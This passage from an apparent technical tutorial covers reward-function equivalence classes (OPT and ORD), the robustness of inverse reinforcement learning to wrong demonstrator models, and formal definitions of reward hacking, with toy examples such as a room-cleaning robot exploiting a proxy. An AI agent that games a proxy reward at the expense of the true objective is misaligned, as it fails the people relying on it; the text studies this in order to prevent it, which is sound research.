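which is the advantage A*(s, a). This is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other, so its size is the cost of a mistake. In the example, V* is 2 at home and 4 in town. Staying home costs 1, because it earns nothing now and leaves the driver with 0.5 × 2 = 1 instead of 2. Driving out of town costs 3, because it leaves the driver with 1 instead of 4.

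Shaping with V* lowers every policy's J by V* of the starting state, which is 2 here. Adding this back gives a simple formula for a driver who starts at home:

J(π) = 2 − 1 × (discounted stays at home) − 3 × (discounted drives out of town).

This gives 2 − 1 × 2 = 0 for staying home and 2 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.8 for shuttling, as before.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same A* exactly when they differ by shaping and redistribution. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant multiplies A* by the same constant. Two rewards therefore share an ORD class exactly when each action's loss relative to the best action under one reward is the same positive multiple of its loss under the other. In the earlier example with one state and three actions, the losses for a, b and c are 0, 1 and 3 under (3, 2, 0) and 0, 2 and 6 under (6, 4, 0), so these two rewards share an ORD class. Under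 (3, 0, 2) the losses are 0, 3 and 1, so this reward is in a different ORD class even though a is still the best action.

### Changes that keep only the best policies

For two rewards to share an OPT class, the same actions must cost nothing under both. The other costs can be any positive numbers. Skalse and colleagues express this through what they call an optimality-preserving transformation. R₂ comes from R₁ by such a transformation if there is a function ψ of the states such that, for every state s and action a,

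expected value of [R₂(s, a, s') + γψ(s')] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under R₁.

Using this definition, we can construct a reward function by choosing any number ψ(s) as the new value of each state s. We then set the rewards so that the best actions achieve exactly this value and all other actions fall short of it by any amount.

The matching theorem states that **two rewards have the same optimal policies in a given environment exactly when an optimality-preserving transformation turns one into the other.** The proof uses a standard fact about V*, the best achievable value of each state. V* equals the maximum, over actions, of the expected reward plus the discounted V* of the next state, and it is the only function that satisfies this equation. By the definition above, ψ satisfies the equation for R₂, since at least one action in each state achieves equality and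 none does better. So ψ is the V* of R₂, and the actions that achieve equality are optimal under both R₁ and R₂. Conversely, if two rewards have the same optimal actions, setting ψ to the V* of R₂ satisfies the definition.

To see how much this permits, let ψ be 6 at home and 4 in town.

| State and action | Expected reward needed to reach ψ | Expected reward we choose | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, drive | 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
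| Home, stay | 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Town, stay | 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Town, drive | 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1 | −9 | 10 |

Settling in town is still the best policy, but the order of the other two is reversed.

| Policy | J under the true reward | J under the new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Settle in town | 2 | 6 |
| Shuttle | 0.8 | 2 |
| Stay home | 0 | 4 |

The ranking reverses because the new reward changes the ratio between the two penalties. Staying home makes the home mistake a discounted total of 2 times, and shuttling makes the town mistake a discounted total of 0.4 times. Shuttling is therefore the worse policy when the penalty for driving out of town is more than five times the penalty for staying home. It is three times as large under the true reward and ten times as large under the new one.

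### How the two partitions fit together

If two rewards share an ORD class, their costs are proportional, so the same actions have zero cost under both and the rewards also share an OPT class. The reversal above shows that the converse is false, so ORD is finer than OPT.

We can draw both partitions for the drawbridge example. For any reward, let x be how much better it is to drive than to stay when at home, and let y be how much better it is to stay than to drive when in town, assuming the best choices afterwards. Either number is negative if the other action is better. The true reward is the point (1, 3), and the reward that reversed the ranking is (1, 10). Shaping and redistribution don't move the point, and scaling moves it along a line from the origin. So all the points in one direction from the origin form one ORD class, and the origin, where all policies tie, forms another.

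OPT depends only on whether x and y are positive, negative or zero, so it has nine classes: the four quarters of the plane, the four half-axes between them, and the origin. Each quarter contains infinitely many directions and therefore infinitely many ORD classes. Each half-axis is a single class in both partitions, and so is the origin.

The same pattern holds in larger environments. Any non-empty set of actions can be the best set in each state, so Skalse and Abate count (2^|A| − 1)^|S| classes in OPT. With 10 states and 4 actions, this is about 577 billion. ORD has uncountably many classes there, because it separates rewards that differ in how bad one mistake is relative to another. The partitions coincide only in the simplest cases, such as one state with two actions, where there is at most one possible mistake and so nothing to compare it with.

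### One environment, any starting point

Both partitions are specific to an environment, because the formula for shaping contains γ, the averages in redistribution depend on τ, and the condition on ψ involves both γ and τ. For instance, swapping the rewards for getting through and being turned back is harmless only because the bridge is open exactly half the time.

If two rewards rank all policies alike for drivers who start at home, they also do so for drivers who start in town, because scaling, shaping and redistribution don't involve the starting point. The ranking itself can depend on the starting point, though. Under the true reward, a driver who starts at home gets a return of 0.8 by shuttling and 0 by staying put, while a driver who starts in town gets 0.4 by shuttling and 4 by staying put.

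This assumes that the driver can reach every state from either starting point. If the bridge never opened, a driver starting at home could never collect a reward in town, so the rewards there could change freely without affecting the ranking. Skalse and Abate suggest deleting unreachable states from the model.

OPT doesn't depend on the starting point because an optimal policy has to choose well in every state, including states it never visits. If maximising J were enough to make a policy optimal, the starting point would matter. For example, if the best choice at home is to stay there, a driver who starts at home and stays maximises J whatever they plan to do in town. A driver who starts in town has to choose well there to maximise J.

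### Rewards that depend only on the state and action

The equivalence classes contain fewer rewards when the reward has the form R(s, a). Skalse and colleagues point out that successor redistribution disappears, because there are no longer separate rewards for each next state that could be raised or lowered to offset one another.

A reward of the form R(s, a) can still be shaped, using the average of the shaping term over next states. With the potential of 4 in town and 0 at home, shaping adds 2 to the reward for setting off if the driver gets through and 0 if not. R(s, a) can't depend on whether the driver gets through, but it can include the average, which is 1. Skalse and Abate note that shaping with an arbitrary potential followed by redistribution can produce a reward of the form R(s, a) even when neither change does so alone. Together, the two changes add γ × (expected Φ of the next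 state) − Φ(s).

Requiring rewards to depend only on the state and action shrinks the classes but eliminates none of them, because averaging any reward over the next states gives a reward of the form R(s, a) in the same class. In the drawbridge example, a reward that may also depend on the next state consists of 8 numbers, and the true reward's ORD class has 7 dimensions. Skalse shows in the doctoral thesis that redistribution accounts for |S||A|(|S| − 1) of these dimensions, which is 4 here, and shaping for |S|, which is 2. Scaling adds the remaining one. When the reward depends only on the state and action, it consists of 4 numbers, and the class has 3 dimensions.

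If rewards can depend only on the state, some equivalence classes contain no reward at all. Suppose each step that begins in town earns r and each step that begins at home earns nothing. If r is positive, staying home loses r/3 and driving out of town loses 2r/3, so the second mistake always loses twice as much as the first. Under the true reward, it loses three times as much. Adding a constant to the reward in both states doesn't change these losses, and a negative r makes home the better place to be. So no reward that depends only on the state ranks all policies as the true reward does, although any positive r makes settling in town the best policy.

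## What is gained and lost with a coarser or finer partition?

ORD separates rewards that OPT groups together, so an algorithm that finds the right ORD class has learned more than one that only finds the right OPT class, but it has also solved a harder problem. In general, a coarser partition makes the right class easier to find, but we learn less about the true reward from finding it.

### Coarser partitions tolerate more errors

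**If a model f is P-robust to g, it is also Q-robust to g for every partition Q that is coarser than P.** This follows from the four conditions in Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness. Two of them (f can produce every output of g, and f and g differ) don't depend on the partition, so they still hold. The other two require certain pairs of rewards to share a class in P, and those pairs also share a class in Q because Q is coarser.

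In the earlier toy case with four rewards, tolerance grows quickly as the partition gets coarser. The table below shows how many of the 255 possible departures from the graded model are tolerable under each partition.

| Partition of the four rewards | Classes | Departures tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 1 | 255 |
| {(6, 4, 0), (3, 2, 0)} and {(2, 3, 0), (4, 6, 0)} | 2 | 15 |
| {(6, 4, 0), (3, 2, 0)}, {(2, 3, 0)} and {(4, 6, 0)} | 3 | 3 |
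| Each reward alone | 4 | 0 |

A finer partition can also rule out a model. The two-level model predicts 10% for both (2, 3, 0) and (4, 6, 0), so it can't be used to tell them apart. It suffices for the partition with two classes but not for the one with three, even if people behave exactly as it predicts.

A partition with a single class is not a useful criterion, because an algorithm could ignore the data and still succeed. Giving each reward its own class isn't useful either, since the algorithm would have to learn the true reward exactly, even from a data source with no ambiguity.

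### From one class to a circle of classes

The example with one state and three actions has several useful partitions between these extremes.

Grouping reward functions by their best actions (OPT) gives 7 classes. The best action can be a, b or c alone, any two of them tied, or all three tied.

Grouping reward functions by how they rank the three actions gives 13 classes: six rankings without ties, three with a tie for first place, three with a tie for last place, and one where all three actions tie.

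**Grouping rewards by how they rank all policies, including randomised ones (ORD), gives infinitely many classes.** To find the class of a non-constant reward, we subtract the lowest of its three numbers from each, then divide by the highest result. This gives a triple with a 1, a 0 and a third number from 0 to 1. Two non-constant rewards share an ORD class exactly when their triples match. For example, (3, 2, 0), (6, 4, 0) and (13, 12, 10) all become (1, 2/3, 0).

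If the ranking is a, then b, then c, the number between 0 and 1 shows how far b lies from c towards a. At 0, b ties with c, and at 1, it ties with a. Each of the six rankings without ties gives one such stretch, and the stretches join end to end at the six rankings with a single tie, forming a closed loop. The constant rewards form one more class, which is not on the loop. Skalse and Abate describe the same shape for any number of options as the surface of a sphere plus its centre, and with three options the sphere is a circle.

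The coarser partitions cut this circle into pieces. The 13 classes are the six stretches, the six joints and the centre. OPT merges the two stretches where a is best with the joint between them, where b and c tie. It does the same for b and for c. The three remaining joints, where two actions tie for best, are separate classes in all three partitions. So an algorithm that learns that a and b are equally good and c is worse has enough information to rank every policy as the true reward does.

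With four actions there are 15 classes by best actions and 75 by ranking, and the circle becomes the surface of an ordinary sphere.

### What the coarser partitions overlook

The rewards (3, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0) rank the actions a, b and c alike, but they order some randomised policies differently. Choosing a or c with equal probability earns 1.5 per step on average under both rewards. Always choosing b earns 2 under the first and 1 under the second, so it beats the even mix only under the first. More generally, a policy that chooses a with probability p and c otherwise beats always choosing b when p is above 2/3 under the first reward, and when p is above 1/3 under the second. The two rewards therefore rank these policies in opposite orders when p is between 1/3 and 2/3.

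OPT also groups (3, 2, 0) with (3, 0, 2), which reverses the order of b and c. This does no harm while the agent can choose a. If a becomes unavailable, an agent that learned (3, 0, 2) when the true reward is (3, 2, 0) will choose c forever. Its true return is then 0, whereas b would have given it 20 (again with γ = 0.9).

The same error can do harm while a is still available. Suppose training starts from a policy that always chooses b, and the algorithm tries c before a. If training stops after moving from b to c, it has raised the learned return from 0 to 20 but lowered the true return from 20 to 0.

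The following table lists possible mistakes when the true reward is (3, 2, 0). All of them would be acceptable if the partition had a single class, and none would be if each reward had its own class.

| Learned reward | Mistake | Best actions (7 classes) | Action ranking (13 classes) | ORD | A choice it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4, 0) | All rewards doubled | Tolerated | Tolerated | Tolerated | None between policies |
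| (13, 12, 10) | 10 added to all | Tolerated | Tolerated | Tolerated | None between policies |
| (3, 1, 0) | b undervalued | Tolerated | Tolerated | Not tolerated | b or an even mix of a and c |
| (3, 0, 2) | b and c swapped | Tolerated | Not tolerated | Not tolerated | b or c |
| (3, 3, 0) | a and b tied | Not tolerated | Not tolerated | Not tolerated | May settle for b instead of a |
| (2, 3, 0) | a and b swapped | Not tolerated | Not tolerated | Not tolerated | a or b |
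| (−3, −2, 0) | All signs reversed | Not tolerated | Not tolerated | Not tolerated | Every choice between two actions |

The table doesn't show that violations differ in severity. An agent that picks an action with the highest learned reward loses at most 1 per step with (3, 3, 0), but can lose 2 per step with (3, 0, 2) if a is unavailable. Yet OPT tolerates (3, 0, 2) and not (3, 3, 0).

### Choosing the partition by its use

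If the learned reward is used only to compute some result h, then Am(h) is the coarsest safe partition. A partition P is safe for h if rewards in the same class always give the same result, which is what P ≼ Am(h) means. Any partition that isn't at least as fine as Am(h) has a class containing two rewards with different results, so an algorithm could find the right class and still produce the wrong result.

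Different uses of the same three numbers lead to different partitions.

| Use of the learned reward | When two rewards are interchangeable | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between a and b only | Both favour the same one, or both are indifferent | 3 |
| Find every best action | They have the same best actions | 7 |
| Rank the three actions | They give the same ranking, including ties | 13 |
| Choose from any list of policies | They share an ORD class | A circle and one more |
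| Subtract costs that become known later, then find the best action | They differ by a constant | A plane |

Unlike the second use, the first doesn't depend on whether c is the best action, but it does depend on which of a and b is better when c is the best. Its partition is therefore neither finer nor coarser than OPT. If a learned reward has both uses, the coarsest safe partition groups rewards that agree on both.

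The last use requires a partition finer than ORD. Suppose the algorithm learns (30, 20, 0), which is in the right ORD class, and we later discover that action a also uses electricity worth 2 units of the true reward. Subtracting these 2 units from the true reward gives (1, 2, 0), so b is now the best action. Subtracting them from the learned reward gives (28, 20, 0), so a still looks best. Scaling a reward doesn't change the best action when we use the reward alone, but it can when we add or subtract something measured on another scale.

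### The case for ORD when the use is unknown

Skalse and Abate consider both OPT and ORD informative in almost any context. There are two reasons to prefer ORD when nobody knows exactly how the learned reward will be used.

Some policies may turn out to be unavailable, too expensive or illegal. If two rewards share an ORD class, the same policies are best under both, whatever the list of candidates. If they don't, the two rewards rank at least one pair of policies differently, and those two policies might be the only ones left. ORD is therefore the coarsest partition that is safe for every list of policies in the environment.

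The other reason is that training rarely finds an optimal policy. The previous section wrote the return of a policy as the best possible return minus the total cost of its mistakes. This lets us work out what happens if the learned reward is in the right OPT class and training stops slightly short of the best learned return:

true shortfall ≤ learned shortfall × the largest ratio of true cost to learned cost for any mistake.

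In the example, choosing b instead of a truly costs 1 per step, and choosing c costs 3.

| Learned reward | Learned cost of b | Learned cost of c | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| (3, 0, 2) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (3, 0, 2.99) | 3 | 0.01 | 300 |

Under the last reward, always choosing c gives a learned return of 29.9, only 0.1 below the maximum, but a true return of 0 instead of 30. By shrinking the learned penalty for c further, we can bring this policy as close to optimal under the learned reward as we like, while keeping that reward in the right OPT class. OPT on its own therefore gives no protection against imperfect optimisation.

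Within an ORD class, the ratio of true return lost to learned return lost is the same for every suboptimal policy. If a policy gets 99% of the way from the worst learned return to the best, it also gets 99% of the way from the worst true return to the best.

Under ORD, fewer kinds of data suffice, and models are robust to fewer errors. Keeping ORD but considering fewer rewards can ease both limits. Suppose every action is either acceptable or not, so that each reward must be 0 or 1. The three actions then have only eight possible rewards, and knowing the best actions is enough to rank all policies, so OPT and ORD coincide on this set. Skalse and Abate warn that such restrictions help only if the true reward belongs to the smaller set and the algorithm always returns a reward from it. If the true reward is (3, 2, 0), an algorithm limited to 0 and 1 might return (1, 0, 0), which has the right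 best action but makes b as bad as c.

### Pairs of rewards that never conflict

A criterion less strict than ORD might let the learned reward miss some distinctions between policies, as long as it never reverses one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies this idea. Reward hacking is when optimising a proxy, an imperfect substitute for the true reward, leads to poor results under the true reward.

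They call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π' such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π').

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. A tie under one reward is allowed even if the other reward distinguishes the two policies.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot picks a fixed set of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then earns more proxy reward than cleaning both other rooms, but less true reward.

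Ignoring details can also be safe or unsafe. Suppose the proxy counts the clean rooms, and the true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. The proxy and the true reward are then unhackable, since any two rooms are worth more than any single room. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, they are hackable, because the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

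Allowing randomised policies removes most of this freedom. If the robot always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, it earns 1.5 on average under the true reward, but only 0.5 under the earlier proxy that ignores the kitchen. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both. The two rewards therefore rank these policies in opposite orders, although they never conflicted over fixed sets of rooms.

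Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that this always happens. **If two rewards are unhackable on the set of all randomised policies, then either they rank all policies alike or one of them gives every policy the same return.**

The three-action example shows why. Each policy assigns probabilities to a, b and c, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. Each reward that isn't constant has a direction in which expected return rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, then from any point inside the triangle there is a small step that raises one return and lowers the other. If they have the same direction, there is no such step, and the rewards are in the same ORD class. The general proof uses a similar argument with discounted visit counts.

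Ignoring bad policies doesn't remove the conflicts. The argument requires only a small region where policies can be varied slightly in every direction. The policies whose return is within some ε of the best contain such a region, however small ε is, and so do the nearly deterministic policies. If a learned reward is outside the true reward's ORD class and isn't constant on the nearly optimal policies, the two rewards conflict on how to rank some of them.

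### Why unhackability gives no partition

Unhackability is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive, so it isn't an equivalence relation. A constant reward never conflicts with another reward, so it is unhackable with both (3, 2, 0) and (−3, −2, 0), even though those two disagree about every pair of actions. If we put every unhackable pair in the same class, all rewards would be in one class.

If the agent never randomises, non-constant rewards can also break transitivity. For example, (3, 3, 0) is unhackable with both (3, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 0) because it gives a and b the same reward. But those two rank a and b in opposite orders, so they aren't unhackable with each other.

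When all randomised policies are allowed, excluding the constant rewards fixes this. Unhackability then becomes an equivalence relation whose classes are the ORD classes. A learned reward that never reverses a comparison must therefore be in the right ORD class, even though never reversing a comparison seems like a weaker requirement.

For finite sets of policies, Skalse, Howe and colleagues showed that every reward has an unhackable partner that isn't constant on the set and ranks the policies differently. To find one, we gradually change the reward and stop when two policies first tie, just before their order would reverse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the theorem needs an extra condition: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With one state and two actions, for example, any reward that isn't constant favours one of the actions, so there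 is no intermediate ranking to stop at.

The finite case includes the set of all deterministic policies. This case offers less safety than it seems to, because an agent that explores or randomises during training follows policies outside this set.

### How serious is a conflict?

The theorem about randomised policies shows that conflicts exist, but not that they are large or that training will encounter them. For instance, (3, 1, 0) is hackable with the true reward (3, 2, 0), but the ratio in the earlier table is 1, so if training stops 0.1 short of the best learned return, the true return is also at most 0.1 short of its best. Requiring the learned reward to be in exactly the same ORD class as the true one rules out (3, 1, 0) just as it rules out a reward with all the signs reversed.

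Skalse, Howe and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts conflicts between the true and proxy returns in both directions, but a policy with a high true return and a low proxy return is usually harmless because training is unlikely to find it. Their example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which won't also learn to solve climate change. They suggest ignoring conflicts where the true returns differ by less than some ε, or weighting conflicts by how likely training is to encounter them.

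Conflicts between a proxy and the true reward can matter in practice. Pan and colleagues (2022) built imperfect proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of them. In some experiments, the true return rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Early success is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward is safe to optimise further.

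*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reaches a similar conclusion about world models, which are an agent's learned approximations of its environment. It proves that when the set of policies is large, it is essentially unavoidable that planning with the approximation reverses the true order of some pair of policies. It then relaxes the definition and calculates how far ahead an agent can plan without violating it. Both papers first require the approximation to order policies exactly as the truth does, and find that most imperfect approximations don't meet this requirement.

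### Doing at least as well as before

Another way to relax the standard is to compare the new policy with an existing one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues (2025), which requires the proxy to be positively correlated with the true reward on the states and actions that a reference policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy.

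Suppose the reference policy chooses a, b and c equally often. Under the true reward (3, 2, 0), it earns about 1.67 per step. The proxy (2, 3, 0) has a correlation of 0.79 with the true reward. Its best action is b, which earns a true reward of 2, more than the reference policy earns. By this standard no hacking has occurred, although the proxy is in the wrong OPT class. If the aim is only to improve on current practice, OPT is finer than necessary.

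This standard doesn't define a partition either, because one reward can be an acceptable proxy for another without the reverse being true. With the same reference policy, (1, 3, 0) is an acceptable proxy for (3, 2, 0), since it leads to b, which earns 2 under (3, 2, 0), more than the reference policy's 1.67. But (3, 2, 0) is not an acceptable proxy for (1, 3, 0), since it leads to a, which earns 1 under (1, 3, 0), less than the reference policy's 1.33.

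Its main weakness is that it does not cover actions the reference policy avoids. If that policy chooses only a and b, the proxy (3, 2, 10) matches the true reward perfectly on those actions. But optimising the proxy leads to c, which has a true reward of 0. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the new policy for straying from the reference policy. This guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward, but *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes the guarantee as weak when the proxy is the worst one that the correlation allows.

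*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition, which it describes as less strict than unhackability. It corrects the proxy with feedback instead of restraining the policy. It proves that an optimal policy for the corrected reward does at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward. Like OPT, this result concerns optimal policies, so by itself it doesn't cover an agent whose training stops early.

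## How far can demonstrations, and a wrong model of the demonstrator, be trusted?

A demonstrator who never makes a mistake reveals which actions are best, but not how much worse the others are. If the demonstrator's mistakes follow a known pattern, they reveal more, often enough to rank every policy. But the pattern has to be assumed, and if the assumption is wrong, the learned reward may be in the wrong equivalence class. Skalse and Abate worked out exactly when this happens for the three behavioural models that most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms use.

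### Three models of a demonstrator

The optimality model assumes that the demonstrator takes only optimal actions. When several actions are optimal, we don't expect the frequency of each to carry information about the reward, so Skalse and Abate record only which actions the demonstrator takes.

**Boltzmann rationality.** The demonstrator takes every action sometimes, and better actions more often:

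π(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a')),

where the sum runs over all actions a' in state s. The positive number β is the inverse temperature. If β is close to 0, the demonstrator chooses almost at random. If β is large, the demonstrator almost always takes a best action.

**Maximal causal entropy.** The demonstrator trades reward against unpredictability, by maximising the expected value of

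Σ γᵗ [R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + αH(π(sₜ))].

H is the entropy of the choice in a state. It is 0 if the demonstrator always takes the same action there, and log |A| if all actions are equally likely. The positive weight α determines how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. The best policy for this objective has the same form as a Boltzmann policy, but with a "soft" Q-function in place of Q*:

- π(a | s) = exp(Qˢ(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Qˢ(s, a')/α)
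- Qˢ(s, a) = expected value of R(s, a, s') + γVˢ(s')
- Vˢ(s) = α log Σ exp(Qˢ(s, a')/α)

In the earlier example with one state and three actions, every action leads back to the same state, so the entropy model with weight α makes the same predictions as the Boltzmann model with β = 1/α. If β = α = 1, both give the probabilities calculated earlier for the true reward (3, 2, 0): 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. The optimality model always predicts action a.

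With more states, the two noisy models can disagree even about which action is the most likely. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a choice between a direct train journey and one that is slightly faster, but only if the traveller makes every connection. Suppose the traveller picks a route, makes one more choice on the way, and then the journey ends. On the faster route, the right choice earns 10 and the wrong one earns 0. On the direct route, either choice earns 9.5. With γ = 0.9, Q* is 9 for the faster route and 8.55 for the direct one. A Boltzmann traveller with β = 1 takes the faster route 61% of the time. An entropy-maximising traveller with α = 1 takes the direct route 54% of the time, because the second choice there can be made completely at random without losing reward. Skalse and Abate suggest that the entropy-maximising model could plausibly describe people with limited powers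 of reasoning, who tend to avoid plans that a small mistake would ruin.

### What the demonstrations reveal if the model is right

**The Boltzmann model determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution.** If we compare how often the demonstrator takes an action a and a best action a*, the formula gives

log [π(a | s) / π(a* | s)] = βA*(s, a).

Dividing the log odds of a mistake against the best action by β gives the mistake's A*, whose size is the return lost by making it. In the drawbridge example, a Boltzmann driver with β = 1 sets off from home 73.1% of the time and stays in town 95.3% of the time. The log odds of these choices are 1 and 3, which are the true losses in return from staying at home and from driving out of town. Two rewards have the same A* exactly when they differ by shaping and redistribution, so these are the only changes that can't be detected from the data. ORD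 ignores these changes and positive scaling, so the Boltzmann data narrow down the reward further than ORD requires and are enough to rank all policies.

**The entropy model has the same ambiguity.** Taking the logarithm of its policy gives

α log π(a | s) = expected value of [R(s, a, s') + γVˢ(s')] − Vˢ(s).

The right-hand side is the expected reward after shaping with the potential Vˢ. Every reward that explains the demonstrations is therefore equivalent, up to shaping and redistribution, to the single reward α log π. Conversely, shaping and redistribution shift every policy's expected return by the same amount and don't change the entropy term, so the same policy remains optimal for the objective.

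**Optimal behaviour determines only the reward's OPT class**, because it shows only which actions are optimal in each state. Skalse and Abate prove that it can't determine the ORD class in general, since OPT has finitely many classes and ORD has uncountably many. The only exception is an environment with one state and two actions.

Demonstrations can't identify even the OPT class unless the demonstrator takes all the optimal actions. A demonstrator who breaks ties alphabetically will always choose a under both (3, 2, 0) and (3, 3, 0). Skalse and Abate show that no other rule for breaking ties avoids the problem. With three actions, for example, there are seven OPT classes and seven non-empty sets of actions the demonstrator could take, and each class needs its own set. The three classes with a single best action take {a}, {b} and {c}. If a and b tie for best, the only set left for the demonstrator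 is {a, b}, and the same goes for the other two pairs. That leaves {a, b, c} for a three-way tie, so the demonstrator has to take every optimal action in every class.

Noisy demonstrations can therefore be more useful than perfect ones, as Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan argue in *Irrationality can help reward inference* (2019). The benefit depends on knowing how the demonstrator errs.

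### Finding the best policies with the wrong model

Suppose the algorithm assumes a behavioural model f but the demonstrator follows g. If f suffices for a partition, it tolerates g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some function t that replaces each reward with one from the same class.

Relative to OPT, the Boltzmann model tolerates any demonstrator who takes every action with nonzero probability and takes the optimal actions most often. If several actions are optimal in a state, they must share the highest probability.

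To see why no other demonstrator is tolerable, suppose that g(R) is the Boltzmann policy for a reward t(R) that has the same optimal policies as R. The most frequent actions under g(R) are the optimal actions for t(R), and therefore for R, so the demonstrator fits the description.

Conversely, suppose a demonstrator fits it and has policy π for the reward R. We set Q(s, a) = log π(a | s)/β, then give each action an expected reward of Q(s, a) minus γ times the expected highest Q in the next state. The Q* of this new reward is Q, so the Boltzmann model predicts exactly π for it. Its optimal actions are the most frequent ones under π, which are also the optimal actions for R, so the new reward is in the same OPT class as R and we can use it as t(R).

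The next table shows what an algorithm that assumes β = 1 would learn from five demonstrators, all with the true reward (3, 2, 0). We get the learned reward by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the lowest logarithm from each.

| Demonstrator | a | b | c | Learned reward | Right OPT class | Right ORD class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | (3, 2, 0) | Yes | Yes |
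| Boltzmann, β = 2 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% | (6, 4, 0) | Yes | Yes |
| Picks at random 10% of the time, otherwise a | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | (3.3, 0, 0) | Yes | No |
| Avoids b | 50% | 10% | 40% | (1.6, 0, 1.4) | Yes | No |
| Has a habit of choosing b | 40% | 50% | 10% | (1.4, 1.6, 0) | No | No |

The model tolerates a lot of noise, as long as no worse action becomes the most common choice. The demonstrator who avoids b chooses the worst action four times as often as the second best, but the algorithm still finds that a is best. A habit is more dangerous than much larger random errors because it can change which action is most common. With several states, the condition must hold in each one. If a driver stays at home 60% of the time out of habit, the algorithm would infer that home is the better place to stay, however sensibly the driver behaves in town.

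Limits on what the demonstrator can do have a similar effect. Suppose action a is unavailable to the demonstrator but the algorithm doesn't know this. A Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 then chooses b 88% of the time and c 12% of the time, so the algorithm infers that a is the worst of the three, although it is the best. Freedman and colleagues studied what happens when the algorithm is wrong about which options the demonstrator had and found, according to Skalse and Abate, that such errors can be catastrophic.

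The condition on ties is stricter than many applications need. If the true reward is (3, 3, 0) and the demonstrator chooses a 48% of the time and b 47%, the algorithm learns that a is slightly better. The learned reward is then in the wrong OPT class, but an agent that always chooses a still behaves optimally.

The requirement that every action have a nonzero probability also matters less than it seems. It is there because the Boltzmann model never assigns an action a probability of exactly zero. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat an action that never occurs as one with a small probability. If so, an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality can also learn the best action from a flawless demonstrator.

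**The optimality model tolerates no error.** Its ambiguity equals OPT, and we saw earlier that a model whose ambiguity equals the partition tolerates none. For example, the demonstrator in the table who picks at random 10% of the time eventually takes all three actions. An algorithm that assumes optimality must conclude that all three are optimal, and so that the person doesn't care what happens. Under the Boltzmann model, the same demonstrations identify action a as the only best one.

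**For the entropy model, Skalse and Abate found no simple description of the errors it tolerates relative to OPT.** The general result still requires that, for every reward R, the demonstrator's policy be the entropy-maximising policy for some reward with the same optimal policies as R. But this condition doesn't reduce to a simple rule about which actions the demonstrator takes most often.

The train journeys show that an algorithm that assumes either the entropy or the Boltzmann model can go wrong when the traveller follows the other, even relative to OPT. The entropy-maximising traveller takes the direct route 54% of the time, so an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that this route is better, when it is worse. For the opposite error, suppose the direct route earns 10.5 instead of 9.5, which makes it the better one. A Boltzmann traveller then takes it 61% of the time.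 An algorithm that assumes entropy maximisation would predict about 75%, because it assumes the traveller also values the freedom to make either choice. To explain the lower figure, it infers that the direct route earns about 9.8, less than the 10 available on the faster one.

Skalse and Abate describe the optimality model as highly sensitive to misspecification, the Boltzmann model as robust to at least moderate misspecification, and the entropy model as somewhere in between.

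### Ranking all policies with the wrong model

The Boltzmann model's tolerance shrinks a lot if we need the ORD class. **Relative to ORD, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong inverse temperature and nothing else.**

This follows from the three changes that keep a reward in its ORD class. Shaping and redistribution don't change A*, so they don't change a Boltzmann policy. Multiplying the reward by a positive number k multiplies A* by k, which has the same effect on the policy as replacing β with kβ. So if g(R) = f(t(R)) and t preserves the ORD class, then g is a Boltzmann model with a different β.

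For example, suppose the true reward is (3, 2, 0) and the algorithm assumes β = 2 when the true value is 1. The log-odds between the actions are half as large as β = 2 would produce for this reward, so the algorithm learns (1.5, 1, 0), which is in the same ORD class as the true reward.

The number k can be different for each reward function. The model therefore allows for a population in which people with one reward function choose carefully and people with another choose carelessly, but not for one person whose care varies between states. Suppose the driver in the drawbridge example has β = 1 at home but pays more attention in town, where β = 2. An algorithm that assumes β = 1 everywhere learns that staying at home costs 1 and driving out of town costs 6, when the true costs are 1 and 3. Because the learned ratio is above five, the algorithm wrongly ranks shuttling below staying at home.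 It still gets the best policy right, because the driver chooses the best action most often in both places.

**Under the entropy model, inference is robust only to a wrong entropy weight.** Again, shaping and redistribution have no effect on the policy. Multiplying the reward by k changes the objective from J + α × entropy to kJ + α × entropy. Dividing this by k gives J + (α/k) × entropy, so the demonstrator behaves as if it had the original reward and an entropy weight of α/k.

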